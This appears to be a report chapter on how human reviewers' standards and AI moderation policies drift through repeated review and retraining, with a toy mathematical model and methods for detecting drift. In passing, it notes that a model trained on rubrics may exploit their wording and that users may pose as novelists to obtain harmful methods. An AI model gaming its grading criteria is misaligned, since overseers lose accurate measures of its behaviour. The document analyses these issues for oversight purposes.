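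## How reviewers' standards move over time

Suppose the reviewer who allowed the novelist's question about burglar alarms sees the same exchange a year later and marks it as a violation. The written policy is the same, and the screen shows no suggestion either time. She may have made a mistake, as people often do on close cases. But she has read tens of thousands of conversations since then, and they may have changed what looks serious to her. She may have learned to notice details she used to overlook, or grown used to a different kind of answer from the assistant.

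Slips are random and largely cancel out across a team. The other causes can move everyone's standards in the same direction. When that happens, reviewers keep agreeing with one another and with their auditors while the policy changes.

### When violations become rare

People often widen a category when examples of it become scarce. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, but the first group's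 answers had hardly changed.

In one experiment, the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the students still broadened what they counted as blue. In another, the researchers asked some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and offered some of those students a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent people. The request alone didn't weaken the effect, while the bonus seems to have weakened it without removing it. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed the category.

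The effect also appeared in a task where threatening faces became rare, and in another much closer to review work. In the second, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

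These students had no written rules and relied on their own sense of what was ethical, so the results apply best to the parts of a policy that leave reviewers to judge what counts as "graphic" or "too detailed".

The basic colour result has held up. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated it. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, failed to replicate a related study in which women judged whether bodies were overweight. But the participants rarely saw the ambiguous bodies most likely to show the effect, so the failure is weak evidence against the effect.

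### When people miss rare cases instead

Research on airport security and medical scans has long found, by contrast, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to feedback. They analysed 51 people who did a version of the dot task twice, once being told after each answer whether it was right and once without feedback. Both times, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, but with it they called fewer of them blue and missed some of the bluest. A second experiment with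 rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar result, except that people who did the feedback version first did not widen the category when they later did the version without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, they can track only how often they say "blue". When that falls, they may suspect that they have become too strict about the word and relax. With feedback, they can track their mistakes. Suppose somebody misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 dots, half of them blue, that makes 50 errors of each kind. If only 60 are blue, the same person misses 6 blue dots and wrongly calls 94 others blue. Almost all the error messages are now about false alarms, so the person says "blue" less often.

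Feedback also matters in tasks that need expertise, but the widening is less reliable there. Caruso and colleagues describe work in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but neither group's standard moved significantly without it. Fingerprint examiners behaved the same way in a study that Lyu and colleagues cite. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, widening without feedback was too weak to distinguish from chance. People in that study who had just seen few targets, with feedback, stayed more reluctant to report them in the next set of images. A reviewer who moves from one queue to another may similarly keep a standard formed on the first.

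Reviewers may also miss rare cases without feeling any doubt, which leaves them no reason to escalate. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, participants missed a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, and they were comparatively confident when they made these errors.

### What this predicts for a changing queue

The mix of cases in a review queue changes as the model improves, for example because software removes obvious violations before review. Based on the experiments, how reviewers' standards shift should depend on which way the mix changes and what reviewers learn about their mistakes.

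| Violations in the queue | Little or no feedback | Feedback after every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Become rarer | Stricter, or no change | More lenient, with some clear violations missed |
| Become more common | More lenient, or no change | Stricter |

Most reviewers probably get little feedback. An audit may cover a few per cent of their verdicts, with results arriving weeks later, and some reviewers never see their scores. Reviewers do learn of mistakes from successful appeals, but almost all of these mistakes are false alarms, so appeals may make reviewers more lenient. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how delayed or partial feedback affects these shifts.

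Suppose a weekly queue of 1,000 cases contains 460 clear violations, 200 borderline cases and 340 harmless ones. Reviewers mark all the clear violations and a fifth of the borderline cases as violations, for a total of 500. The model then improves, and the queue now holds 60 clear violations, 200 borderline cases and 740 harmless ones. Reviewers would record 100 violations under the same standard, but 160 if they had begun to mark half of the borderline cases.

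A manager who sees the violation rate fall to 16%, rather than 10%, will underestimate how much the model has improved. Each week, reviewers mark as "violates" 60 borderline cases that they would once have marked "allowed", although the rule has not changed. A model retrained on those verdicts will learn the stricter standard.

An improvement can also make violations more common in the queue, as probably happened when Meta began to rank cases by likely harm. If the pattern from the dot experiments holds here, reviewers who suddenly see far more serious violations could start to let borderline posts through.

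These predictions are tentative because the experiments lasted minutes or hours, not months, and participants made quick decisions about simple material. The results are better evidence that changing the mix of cases can shift people's standards than of how far a moderator's standards would shift.

### Criteria that form during grading

Reviewers' standards can also change because of what the model produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's default task was to identify and describe up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good answer and graded answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The software then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

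The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing.

Two participants wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any answer that contained another kind of entity. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned a hashtag such as "#Nike" into the entity "Nike" and had to decide whether this broke the rule against extracting hashtags, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

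More recent work suggests that this isn't limited to software developers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts and lay users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria after reading only a prompt, then again after seeing a model's answer. The second set of criteria converged on features present in the answer. Criteria written by language models did the same. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying only on language models could tie the criteria to flawed answers.

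Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs. They compare this to how courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. But their sessions allowed at most 40 minutes for the task, so they could not observe whether the criteria eventually stabilise.

### When a changed standard is learning

Some of these changes are improvements. The instruction not to extract hashtags was unclear about "Nike", but nobody noticed until the model produced an example. Settling the question made the rule more precise, as judges improve the law when they add a relevant fact.

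The move from "all" to "most" is harder to classify. Perhaps the participants learned that an occasional common noun did no harm and their first rule was too strict. Or they may have lowered the standard because the model kept failing. The grades would look the same either way. It would help to ask whether they would have made the same change after seeing a model that always met the original rule. Only a reason based on what users need, rather than on how often the model fails, would still apply.

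If an AI assistant's answers to novelists gradually become more detailed, a reviewer who once objected to an answer that named the make of an alarm sensor may come to see such detail as normal. Her new standard might be right, because the extra detail may turn out to be harmless, but the system she is checking has influenced the standard she checks it against.

Even a good change in a reviewer's standards creates a problem if the old verdicts stay in the training data. Participants in the study could go back and change their grades, and several were glad to, but a moderator's earlier verdicts usually belong to closed cases. If she allowed something in March and correctly marks it as a violation in September, a model trained on both verdicts learns an average of her old and new standards.

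One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they no longer thought was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues suggest that this consistency may be good labelling practice but is bad for matching the grader's real preferences. The participants, however, were writing their own criteria. A reviewer applying someone else's policy has a better reason to be consistent, and should tell the people who can change the policy when a rule seems wrong.

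### A million votes on unchanged models

The largest study of moving standards uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, such as OpenAI's dated releases and models whose weights were public. This left 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, which visitors judged repeatedly as better models appeared around them. Chen and colleagues then estimated

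chance of "both are bad" = α*ₚ* + β × months since May 2023

where α*ₚ* is a separate baseline for each pair, *p*. The baseline absorbs how good the two models are, so β measures only how votes on the same pair changed.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. In 2024 alone it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

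Voters' preference for the stronger model held steady in 2024. Among votes for one answer or the other, the share that went to the stronger model had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell for several months, but there were far fewer votes that year and they covered fewer models.

The increase in "both are bad" votes could also have come from harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, or a new page design, so Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate under many restrictions.

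| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same pair, adjusted for prompt language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
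| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

Individual voters' standards rose over time, so changes in who was voting can't fully explain the trend. Practice doesn't explain most of the rise either, because standards still rose by 1.50 points a month after adjusting for how many votes a person had already cast. Later newcomers also started with higher standards than earlier ones, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere. If reviewers behave similarly, replacing a team will not restore its old standard.

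Reviewers' standards seem to change slowly. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next. A standard built up over long experience explains this better than a brief contrast between neighbouring answers does.

The main uncertainty is whether people asked harder questions over time in ways that the difficulty labels missed, which can't be checked directly because the data contain no text. The rise on easy prompts makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but the best check, on frequently repeated prompts, was too imprecise to settle it. The study also identifies voters by network address, so a "same voter" may sometimes be several people sharing a connection.

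Chen and colleagues also cannot tell whether voters demanded better answers or noticed more flaws in them. The difference matters a great deal for a policy. A reviewer who starts to catch violations she used to overlook would record more of them, and so would one who starts to object to harmless details, but the first is applying the same rule more accurately while the second has changed it.

### Removing the shared movement

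The movement was similar across models, so it can be corrected for. Chen and colleagues measured the trend in "both are bad" votes for each of the 18 unchanged models with the most suitable data. Seventeen had a significant rise, so a company that looked only at its own model's votes would usually have concluded that the model was getting worse.

For each model, they then estimated how much votes had shifted each month on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that shift from the model's own figures. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 21% in May, while rejections on the other unchanged pairs rise by 5.5 points. The corrected figure for May is 15.5%, so the model's apparent decline almost disappears. Across the 18 models, this correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

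The correction removes anything that affected all the pairs alike, so it works whatever the reason votes moved. For the same reason, its success doesn't prove that voters were the cause. It also wouldn't remove a shift confined to one kind of case. If reviewers became more lenient only about fiction, checking their verdicts on unchanged spam posts wouldn't reveal it, so a company's reference set would need to include fiction.

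Some of the change in reviewers' standards may also be worth keeping. If people now need better answers than they did in 2023, a company has good reason to measure how satisfied they are now. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures.

### Why absolute verdicts move more than comparisons

"Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, because the voter compares the answers with a standard held in mind. "A is better" is a comparison between two answers on the screen. If *q_A* and *q_B* are the quality of the answers as the voter sees them, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then the vote is

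"both are bad" if max(*q_A*, *q_B*) < *r*

and otherwise the voter picks the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale. A voter who accepts anything above 5.5 picks the second. If the voter's minimum rises to 6.5, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks the second answer is better. The minimum, *r*, plays no part in deciding which answer is better.

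The formula alone does not guarantee that the stronger model will keep winning the same share of the remaining votes. As *r* rises, some comparisons drop out, and those that remain could be easier or harder to judge. The flat trend in 2024 is therefore a finding about these voters and may not hold elsewhere.

Most review queues ask for an absolute verdict on each case because the operator has to decide what to do with it. Knowing that one post is worse than another doesn't settle whether either falls past the policy's cut-off and should come down. Shifting standards are less of a problem for raters who train AI assistants by choosing the better of two answers than for reviewers who decide whether a conversation breaks the rules.

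For some decisions, a company could show reviewers a stored case exactly at the cut-off and ask whether the new case is worse, rather than asking them to judge the new case on its own. This should keep the standard steadier, but only where the two cases are similar enough to compare.

### Experts who rate the same idea twice

Experts are not perfectly consistent judges either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-written ideas and one from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know it would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and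 clarity.

The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. There is clearer evidence that individuals were inconsistent. The reliability of their overall scores was 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between a person's two ratings. By the study's calculation, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise, so a researcher who gave an idea 5 in the first round and 8 in the second may not have changed standards.

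In Zhang and colleagues' study, neither the level of the ratings nor the weight people gave to each quality changed by a statistically significant amount. The data therefore don't establish their conclusion that the level drifted while the weights stayed stable.

The study also shows how a moving standard could make a model appear to improve. After the first round, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the scores and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval is too wide to tell whether the tuning helped, partly because the correction relied on a single noisy rating per person in each round. A company that wants to detect a change in its reviewers' standards will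 need many repeated cases, even if each reviewer sees only a few.

### What a written rule changes

Arena's voters are members of the public who decide whether an answer is good enough for them, so they can come to expect more from AI without making a mistake. Trained reviewers decide whether a case breaks a rule that somebody else wrote, and they are wrong if they come to expect more than the rule requires. Training, examples and audits should also hold reviewers closer to a fixed standard, so the rise of 1.71 points a month is not an estimate of how fast a moderation team would drift. No published study seems to have given moderators or reviewers of AI conversations the same cases a year apart.

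How well a written rule keeps reviewers' standards from shifting probably depends on its wording. A ban on "working instructions for disabling an alarm" gives a reviewer something specific to look for in each answer. Under a ban on "excessive detail", she has to decide what is excessive, and she is likely to judge that by the answers she has grown used to.

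## What repeated rounds of review do to a policy

Selection, error, suggestions and shifting standards may each move a policy only slightly in one round of retraining. Over many rounds, these changes can level off or accumulate. In a small model, the outcome depends mainly on where reviewers get their standard. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from published work.

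### One round

Put severity on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a cut-off of 6 out of 10 becomes 0.60. In each round, reviewers judge a batch of cases and the company retrains its system on their verdicts. Five quantities matter:

- θ is the cut-off the system currently applies.
- *h* is the cut-off reviewers would apply by their own standard.
- *s* is a constant lean in the verdicts, caused by the way cases reach the queue or by one-sided errors.
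- *a* is the weight reviewers give to the system's suggestion, from 0 to 1.
- λ is the share of the distance towards the verdicts that each retraining covers.

Without suggestions, the verdicts would imply a cut-off of *h* + *s*. Reviewers who see a suggestion average this with the system's own cut-off:

cut-off in the verdicts = (1 − *a*)(*h* + *s*) + *a*θ

Subtracting θ leaves (1 − *a*)(*h* + *s* − θ), and retraining covers a share λ of that distance. So in each round

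change in θ = *k*(*h* + *s* − θ), where *k* = λ(1 − *a*)

Let λ be 0.4 and *a* be 0.5, which makes *k* 0.2. Let *s* be 0.05, or half a point on the ten-point scale. A positive lean raises the cut-off, so the policy becomes more lenient.

### Reviewers who keep their own standard

Suppose reviewers go on judging by a clear written rule, so *h* stays at 0.60 whatever the system does. The policy starts at 0.60 and heads for *h* + *s*, which is 0.65. The remaining distance shrinks by a fifth each round, so the policy moves by 0.010, then 0.008, then 0.0064, and settles at 0.65. After *t* rounds,

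θ = *h* + *s* − *s*(1 − *k*)*ᵗ*

The weight on the suggestion, *a*, affects how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the policy needs 17 rounds instead of about 3 to cover half the distance, but it still ends at 0.65. Anchoring also slows corrections. If the company removes the lean, the policy returns to 0.60, but it takes longer when *a* is high. The policy stops moving altogether only at *a* = 1, where reviewers copy every suggestion.

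### Reviewers who learn the current policy

A company might instead train its reviewers on the system's recent decisions and have auditors score them against those decisions. Their standard then follows the system's cut-off:

change in *h* = *m*(θ − *h*)

Let the gap be *d* = θ − *h*, and let *m* be 0.1, so reviewers close a tenth of the gap each round. In each round θ rises by *k*(*s* − *d*) and *h* rises by *md*, so the gap changes by *ks* − (*k* + *m*)*d*. It stops changing when *d* reaches *ks* / (*k* + *m*), which is 0.033 here.

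Both cut-offs are still moving at that point. The reviewers' standard rises by *m* times the gap, and the system's cut-off rises by the same amount:

drift per round = *mks* / (*m* + *k*)

With these numbers the drift is 0.0033 a round, and it has no limit until the cut-off reaches the end of the scale.

| Round | Policy, if reviewers keep their standard | Policy, if reviewers learn it | Standard of the reviewers who learn it |
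|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.649 | 0.689 | 0.656 |
| 30 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.689 |

For the first five rounds, the two policies are almost identical. After 30 rounds, one has moved by 0.05 and stopped, while the other has moved by 0.12 and is still moving. If the company retrains monthly, 30 rounds take two and a half years.

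Agreement between reviewers and the system is a poor warning sign of drift, because reviewers agree more with the system that drifts. In that system, reviewers learn the policy and stay within about 0.033 of it, while reviewers who keep their own standard end up 0.05 away.

The drift formula can also be written as *s* / (1/*k* + 1/*m*), which shows that the drift depends more on the slower of the two processes. Halving the speed at which reviewers adapt cuts the drift by 40%, while halving *k*, by retraining more cautiously, cuts it by 25%.

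Removing the lean stops the drift but doesn't undo it. If the company removes it after round 30, the policy and the reviewers' standard meet at 0.70 and stay there, because neither the system nor its reviewers have any record of 0.60.

### A weak pull towards the written rule

Most companies probably fall between these extremes. Their reviewers learn from recent decisions but still have the written policy to consult. Suppose that in each round the reviewers also close a share *n* of the distance back to the original standard, *h*₀. The policy then has a limit again:

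θ = *h*₀ + *s*(1 + *m*/*n*)

If the pull of the text is as strong as the pull of current practice, the lean doubles and the policy settles at 0.70. If it is a fifth as strong, the lean grows sixfold and the policy settles at 0.90. With that weaker pull, the policy would take about 47 rounds to get halfway to 0.90. After 30 rounds it would be at 0.71, close to the 0.72 it reaches with no pull from the text. A company could therefore see years of steady drift even in a policy that will eventually settle.

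### Random errors

If the reviewers have no lean but chance errors shift their cut-off up or down by about 0.05 in each round (one standard deviation), each shift moves the policy by *k* times as much, or about 0.01.

If reviewers keep their own standard, the effect of each error shrinks by a fifth every round. Each round also adds a new error, so the policy keeps shifting, but its typical distance from 0.60 stays at 0.01 / √(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.017.

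If reviewers learn the current policy, they absorb part of each error before retraining can correct it. A share *m* / (*m* + *k*) of each error's effect, a third in this example, is permanent. These permanent parts accumulate as a random walk, like the position of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether each step goes left or right. The policy's typical distance from where it began is 0.024 after 30 rounds, 0.037 after 100 and 0.068 after 400.

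Over many rounds of review, a consistent bias changes a policy more than random errors do, because the effect of the bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of random errors grows only with the square root of that number.

### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) set out the theory for models that companies retrain on data the models have influenced. In the paper's terms, a model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data it gives rise to, so retraining would leave it unchanged. A stable model may still be a bad one, as in the example, where a cut-off of 0.65 is stable but wrong by 0.05.

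*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual condition for retraining to reach a stable model, which is that the data must not respond too strongly to a change in the model. For a cut-off fitted by least squares, moving the policy by one unit must move the verdicts by less than one. Reviewers with their own standard meet this condition because their verdicts move by only *a*, or half a unit. Reviewers who learn the policy fail it in the long run, because their standard would catch up completely with any cut-off the company held for long enough.

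Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where retraining leads when the feedback is strong. The outcome in the analysis is partly independent of the model and partly its own doing:

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × current prediction

For example, how long people watch a video depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. Plain retraining converges if β is between −1 and 1, and the result is the stable signal multiplied by α / (1 − β). If β is 1, there is no stable point. The reviewers who keep their standard correspond to a β of 0.5, and those who learn the policy correspond to a long-run β of 1.

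Hardt optimistically concludes that retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback, if there is a suitable penalty on large predictions or rescaling after every round. For example, if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, the system eventually settles on quality.

This is less reassuring for a review system, because the stable signal is whatever doesn't depend on the model, including a constant bias. Retraining would settle on *h* + *s* as readily as on *h*. Hardt also points out that the ranking of the alternatives survives, but their absolute values don't. A policy needs an absolute cut-off, so a system could keep ranking requests correctly from harmless to severe while the point at which it refuses them moved from 0.60 to 0.72.

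Hardt also shows how to predict the end point from three successive versions of a model, by comparing the sizes of the two changes between them. In the example the first three cut-offs are 0.600, 0.610 and 0.618. The second change is 80% of the first, so the method forecasts a final value of 0.650. But the first three cut-offs are the same whether or not reviewers learn the policy, so the forecast is right in one case and badly wrong in the other. Hardt notes that, without further assumptions, the method fails if the part of the outcome that doesn't come from the model varies over time.

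### Training on the system's own decisions

Some systems also learn from cases that no person has reviewed. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a dataset that grows each round by *H* examples labelled by people and *M* labelled by the current model. If a training run makes the model at most δ more biased than its data, they prove that the total added bias never exceeds

δ(1 + *M*/*H*)

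The limit is 10δ if people label one new example in ten, and the formula gives no limit if they label none. The formula has the same form as *s*(1 + *m*/*n*) above, with fresh human labels in place of the written rule. The proof assumes that the model does not influence people's labels, which would not be true of reviewers who see its suggestions.

Taori and Hashimoto's simplest example is a set of indistinguishable photographs of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". Similarly, if reviewers had marked 600 of 1,000 similar requests as violations, the model would mark all of the next 1,000 as violations. Adding those labels to the training data would raise the share of violations from 60% to 80%. A model that labelled a random 60% as violations would keep the share constant, but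 few companies would want to decide live cases at random.

Feedback stayed stable in the experiment on small images, but gender bias grew in the one where models labelled what people were doing in photographs. The toxicity of generated text also grew, but less when the language model sampled words at random according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most likely text.

Keeping old data slows both error correction and drift. In Hardt's analysis of language models, suppose a tenth of each round's new data is real and the rest comes from the current model. If each model trains only on the newest data, the initial error halves in about seven rounds. If the company keeps all earlier data, and began with as much as it adds per round, halving the error takes about 1,500 rounds. In the two-part model above, training on every verdict collected so far would slow drift too, because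 each new batch counts for less. The drift never quite stops, but each doubling of the collection eventually moves the cut-off by only about 0.017.

A simulation with hospital records shows how this kind of feedback can go unnoticed. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. They assumed that doctors moved a patient to palliative care whenever the model predicted death, so false alarms came true and were recorded as correct predictions. They then updated the models once a year on records from 1999 to 2019. The models got worse at identifying patients who were really dying, though performance can look stable or even improved when measured against the corrupted records.

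Adam and colleagues used real patients but simulated the feedback, deliberately assuming the worst case, in which every false alarm came true. In a milder version, a model with a false alarm rate of 20%, half of whose false alarms were caught at random, deteriorated less than a model with a rate of 10% and no correction, although about the same number of errors got through at first. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms removes only the errors closest to it, while random correction also catches some of the confident ones. If this holds for content review, checking a random selection of a system's decisions could protect it better than raising its threshold.

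### What the model leaves out

A real policy covers many topics, and verdicts lean differently on each. If verdicts on fiction lean towards leniency by 0.05 and verdicts on insults lean towards strictness by the same amount, the average cut-off will not move. But after 30 rounds of review by people who learn the policy, the system would be 0.12 more lenient about fiction and 0.12 stricter about insults. A change the system learns on one topic may also carry over to another.

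The model also leaves out policy owners, who in practice may notice that the assistant gives burglary advice too freely and step in. The formulas therefore describe what happens between interventions, and a company that checks its policy often may never reach round 30. But owners who rely on appeals will mostly correct excess strictness, so their corrections will also be biased toward leniency.

Users adapt too. If requests framed as fiction begin to succeed, people who want a working method will start saying they are writing a novel, and the same cut-off will let through more harm. Enforcement can also change the outcomes a system learns from. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias (2020)* examines risk scores that prompt people to act. Suppose a system flags an account, the company warns the user, and the user stops. The account then has a flag but no later violation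 on record, and a system retrained on that record could learn that such accounts were never risky.

Finally, the lean is unlikely to stay constant, because changing the policy also changes what enters the queue. Adam and colleagues cite an extreme example from policing, a proof that if a city sends patrols only in proportion to the crime that patrols discover, the area with slightly more crime eventually gets all of them. A moderation system that sends reviewers only to topics where they have found violations could similarly stop learning about every other topic.

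### Evidence on the whole loop

No published study seems to have followed a deployed AI system's policy through several rounds of review and retraining, so the case for gradual drift through the full loop rests on inference from the loop's parts. Several studies come close, but each leaves out something important.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies models that learn from people's answers and then advise the same people. It shows that this process can settle at a good level or a bad one, and that a company can't tell which if it knows only how well the model matches its staff. In the experiment, 1,408 people chose which of 18 items to pack into a knapsack to get the highest total value within a weight limit. When the suggestions came from a poor model, whose own solutions reached 72% of the best possible value, people achieved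 89%. With a model that reached 92%, people achieved 93%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If each new model exactly matched the previous round's answers, a company that began with the poor model would have one at 89% after one round and would settle at about 92%.

This is encouraging, but Sühr and colleagues did not run successive rounds, and they trained their models on optimal solutions rather than on people's answers. The screen also showed people the value of their own packing and of the suggested one, an unusually firm outside standard that moderators don't have for their verdicts. Even so, some people submitted a solution worse than the suggestion.

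The German tweet-labelling experiment completed a short feedback loop, because the researchers retrained the model behind each student's suggestions on that student's own labels. After only 40 labels, Beck and colleagues found that every personal model disagreed with the fixed model on at least ten tweets. So a few dozen verdicts can change what a reviewer sees next. But the experiment had only two rounds, which is too few to show whether a policy will settle or drift.

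Community Notes is the closest case in a large deployed system, because X scores contributors against outcomes that their own ratings help to decide. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the link between long-standing users' viewpoints and their ratings weakened steadily after X introduced the scores. Notes on uncontroversial topics also gained an advantage in reaching "helpful" status, which was about 9 percentage points in the first 12 weeks and 11.9 in weeks 13 to 26 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 20.6). This looks like gradual adaptation, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew, and Twitter's change of owner could also explain the results. The contributors are also volunteers rating notes, not reviewers whose verdicts retrain a model.

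CaseLaw, Xiaohongshu's precedent system, has all the parts of the loop because it can add its own past decisions to its library. Lu and colleagues give a strong reason to let the library grow, because the average F1 score rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 83.8% with 40,000. But they compared fixed libraries, so their results don't show what happens to a rule after ten batches of the system's own decisions. Outside content review, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of Zillow's house-price estimates, which found that the estimates amplified pricing errors and that overestimates inflated prices. This is evidence that a deployed model can corrupt its own data, but home buyers, unlike reviewers, don't apply a written policy.

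For AI assistants, the evidence is even thinner. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how the meaning of a written criterion can shift during training while its wording stays the same. This can happen because the model's answers improve, the model learns to exploit the wording, or the developer also retrains the AI judge that applies the criterion. A judge retrained on the model's new answers is much like a reviewer who learns the current policy. But Shan and Shao present their account of these shifts as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. In their most direct example, a system's criteria went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific facts such as the correct answer, so the wording changed too.

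The least certain numbers in the model are *m* and *n*, which describe how quickly reviewers adopt current practice and how strongly the written rule pulls them back. Lykouris and Weng in effect set *m* to zero in their theory of moderation, since they assume that reviewers always see a post's true harm. This assumption helps their system learn the right decisions. No study seems to have measured either number for working reviewers. A company could estimate both from its own records if it knew what its reviewers were trained on and gave them some of the same cases each year, without suggestions.

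## Detecting and correcting unintended change

Reviewers and the system can drift together, so a company needs something outside the loop to compare them with. For example, it can have reviewers judge old cases again, or take a random sample of cases that never entered the queue.

### Judging the same cases again

A reference set is a fixed collection of cases that reviewers judge again at intervals. The company mixes the cases into the ordinary queue so that they look new, hides any suggested verdict, and compares the results with earlier rounds. If the rule is the same but the verdicts differ, the reviewers' standard has changed.

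The alternative, drawing a fresh sample each time, takes far more cases. With two independent samples of 500 verdicts each and a violation rate near one half, the standard error of the change is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points, so a rise of 4 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 verdicts in each sample, the standard error is 1.0 point.

Judging the same cases twice helps because the cases can't differ between rounds, so only changed verdicts add noise. If a share *b* of *n* cases change from "allowed" to "violates" and a share *c* change the other way, the violation rate moves by *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

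√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

Suppose 40 of 500 cases change to "violates" and 20 change to "allowed". The violation rate has risen by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two independent samples would need about 2,100 cases each to be as precise. The advantage of comparing the same cases shrinks as reviewers become less consistent, and it would disappear if their decisions were random.

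The shift would not show up in agreement rates alone. In this example, the two rounds agree on 88% of cases, but they would also agree on 88% if all 60 changes had been to "violates", raising the rate by 12 points.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American schoolchildren know, uses this method to check the people who score written answers. *t statistics*, from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the tests, describes the procedure. Current scorers rescore answers from an earlier year, and the supervisor divides the average difference between the old and new scores by its standard error. If the result is outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scoring stops until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, usually a discussion of the answers or retraining. When many answers are rescored, this rule stops scoring about 15% of the time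 even if nothing is wrong. The 500 cases above would give a result of 2.6, which would also stop scoring.

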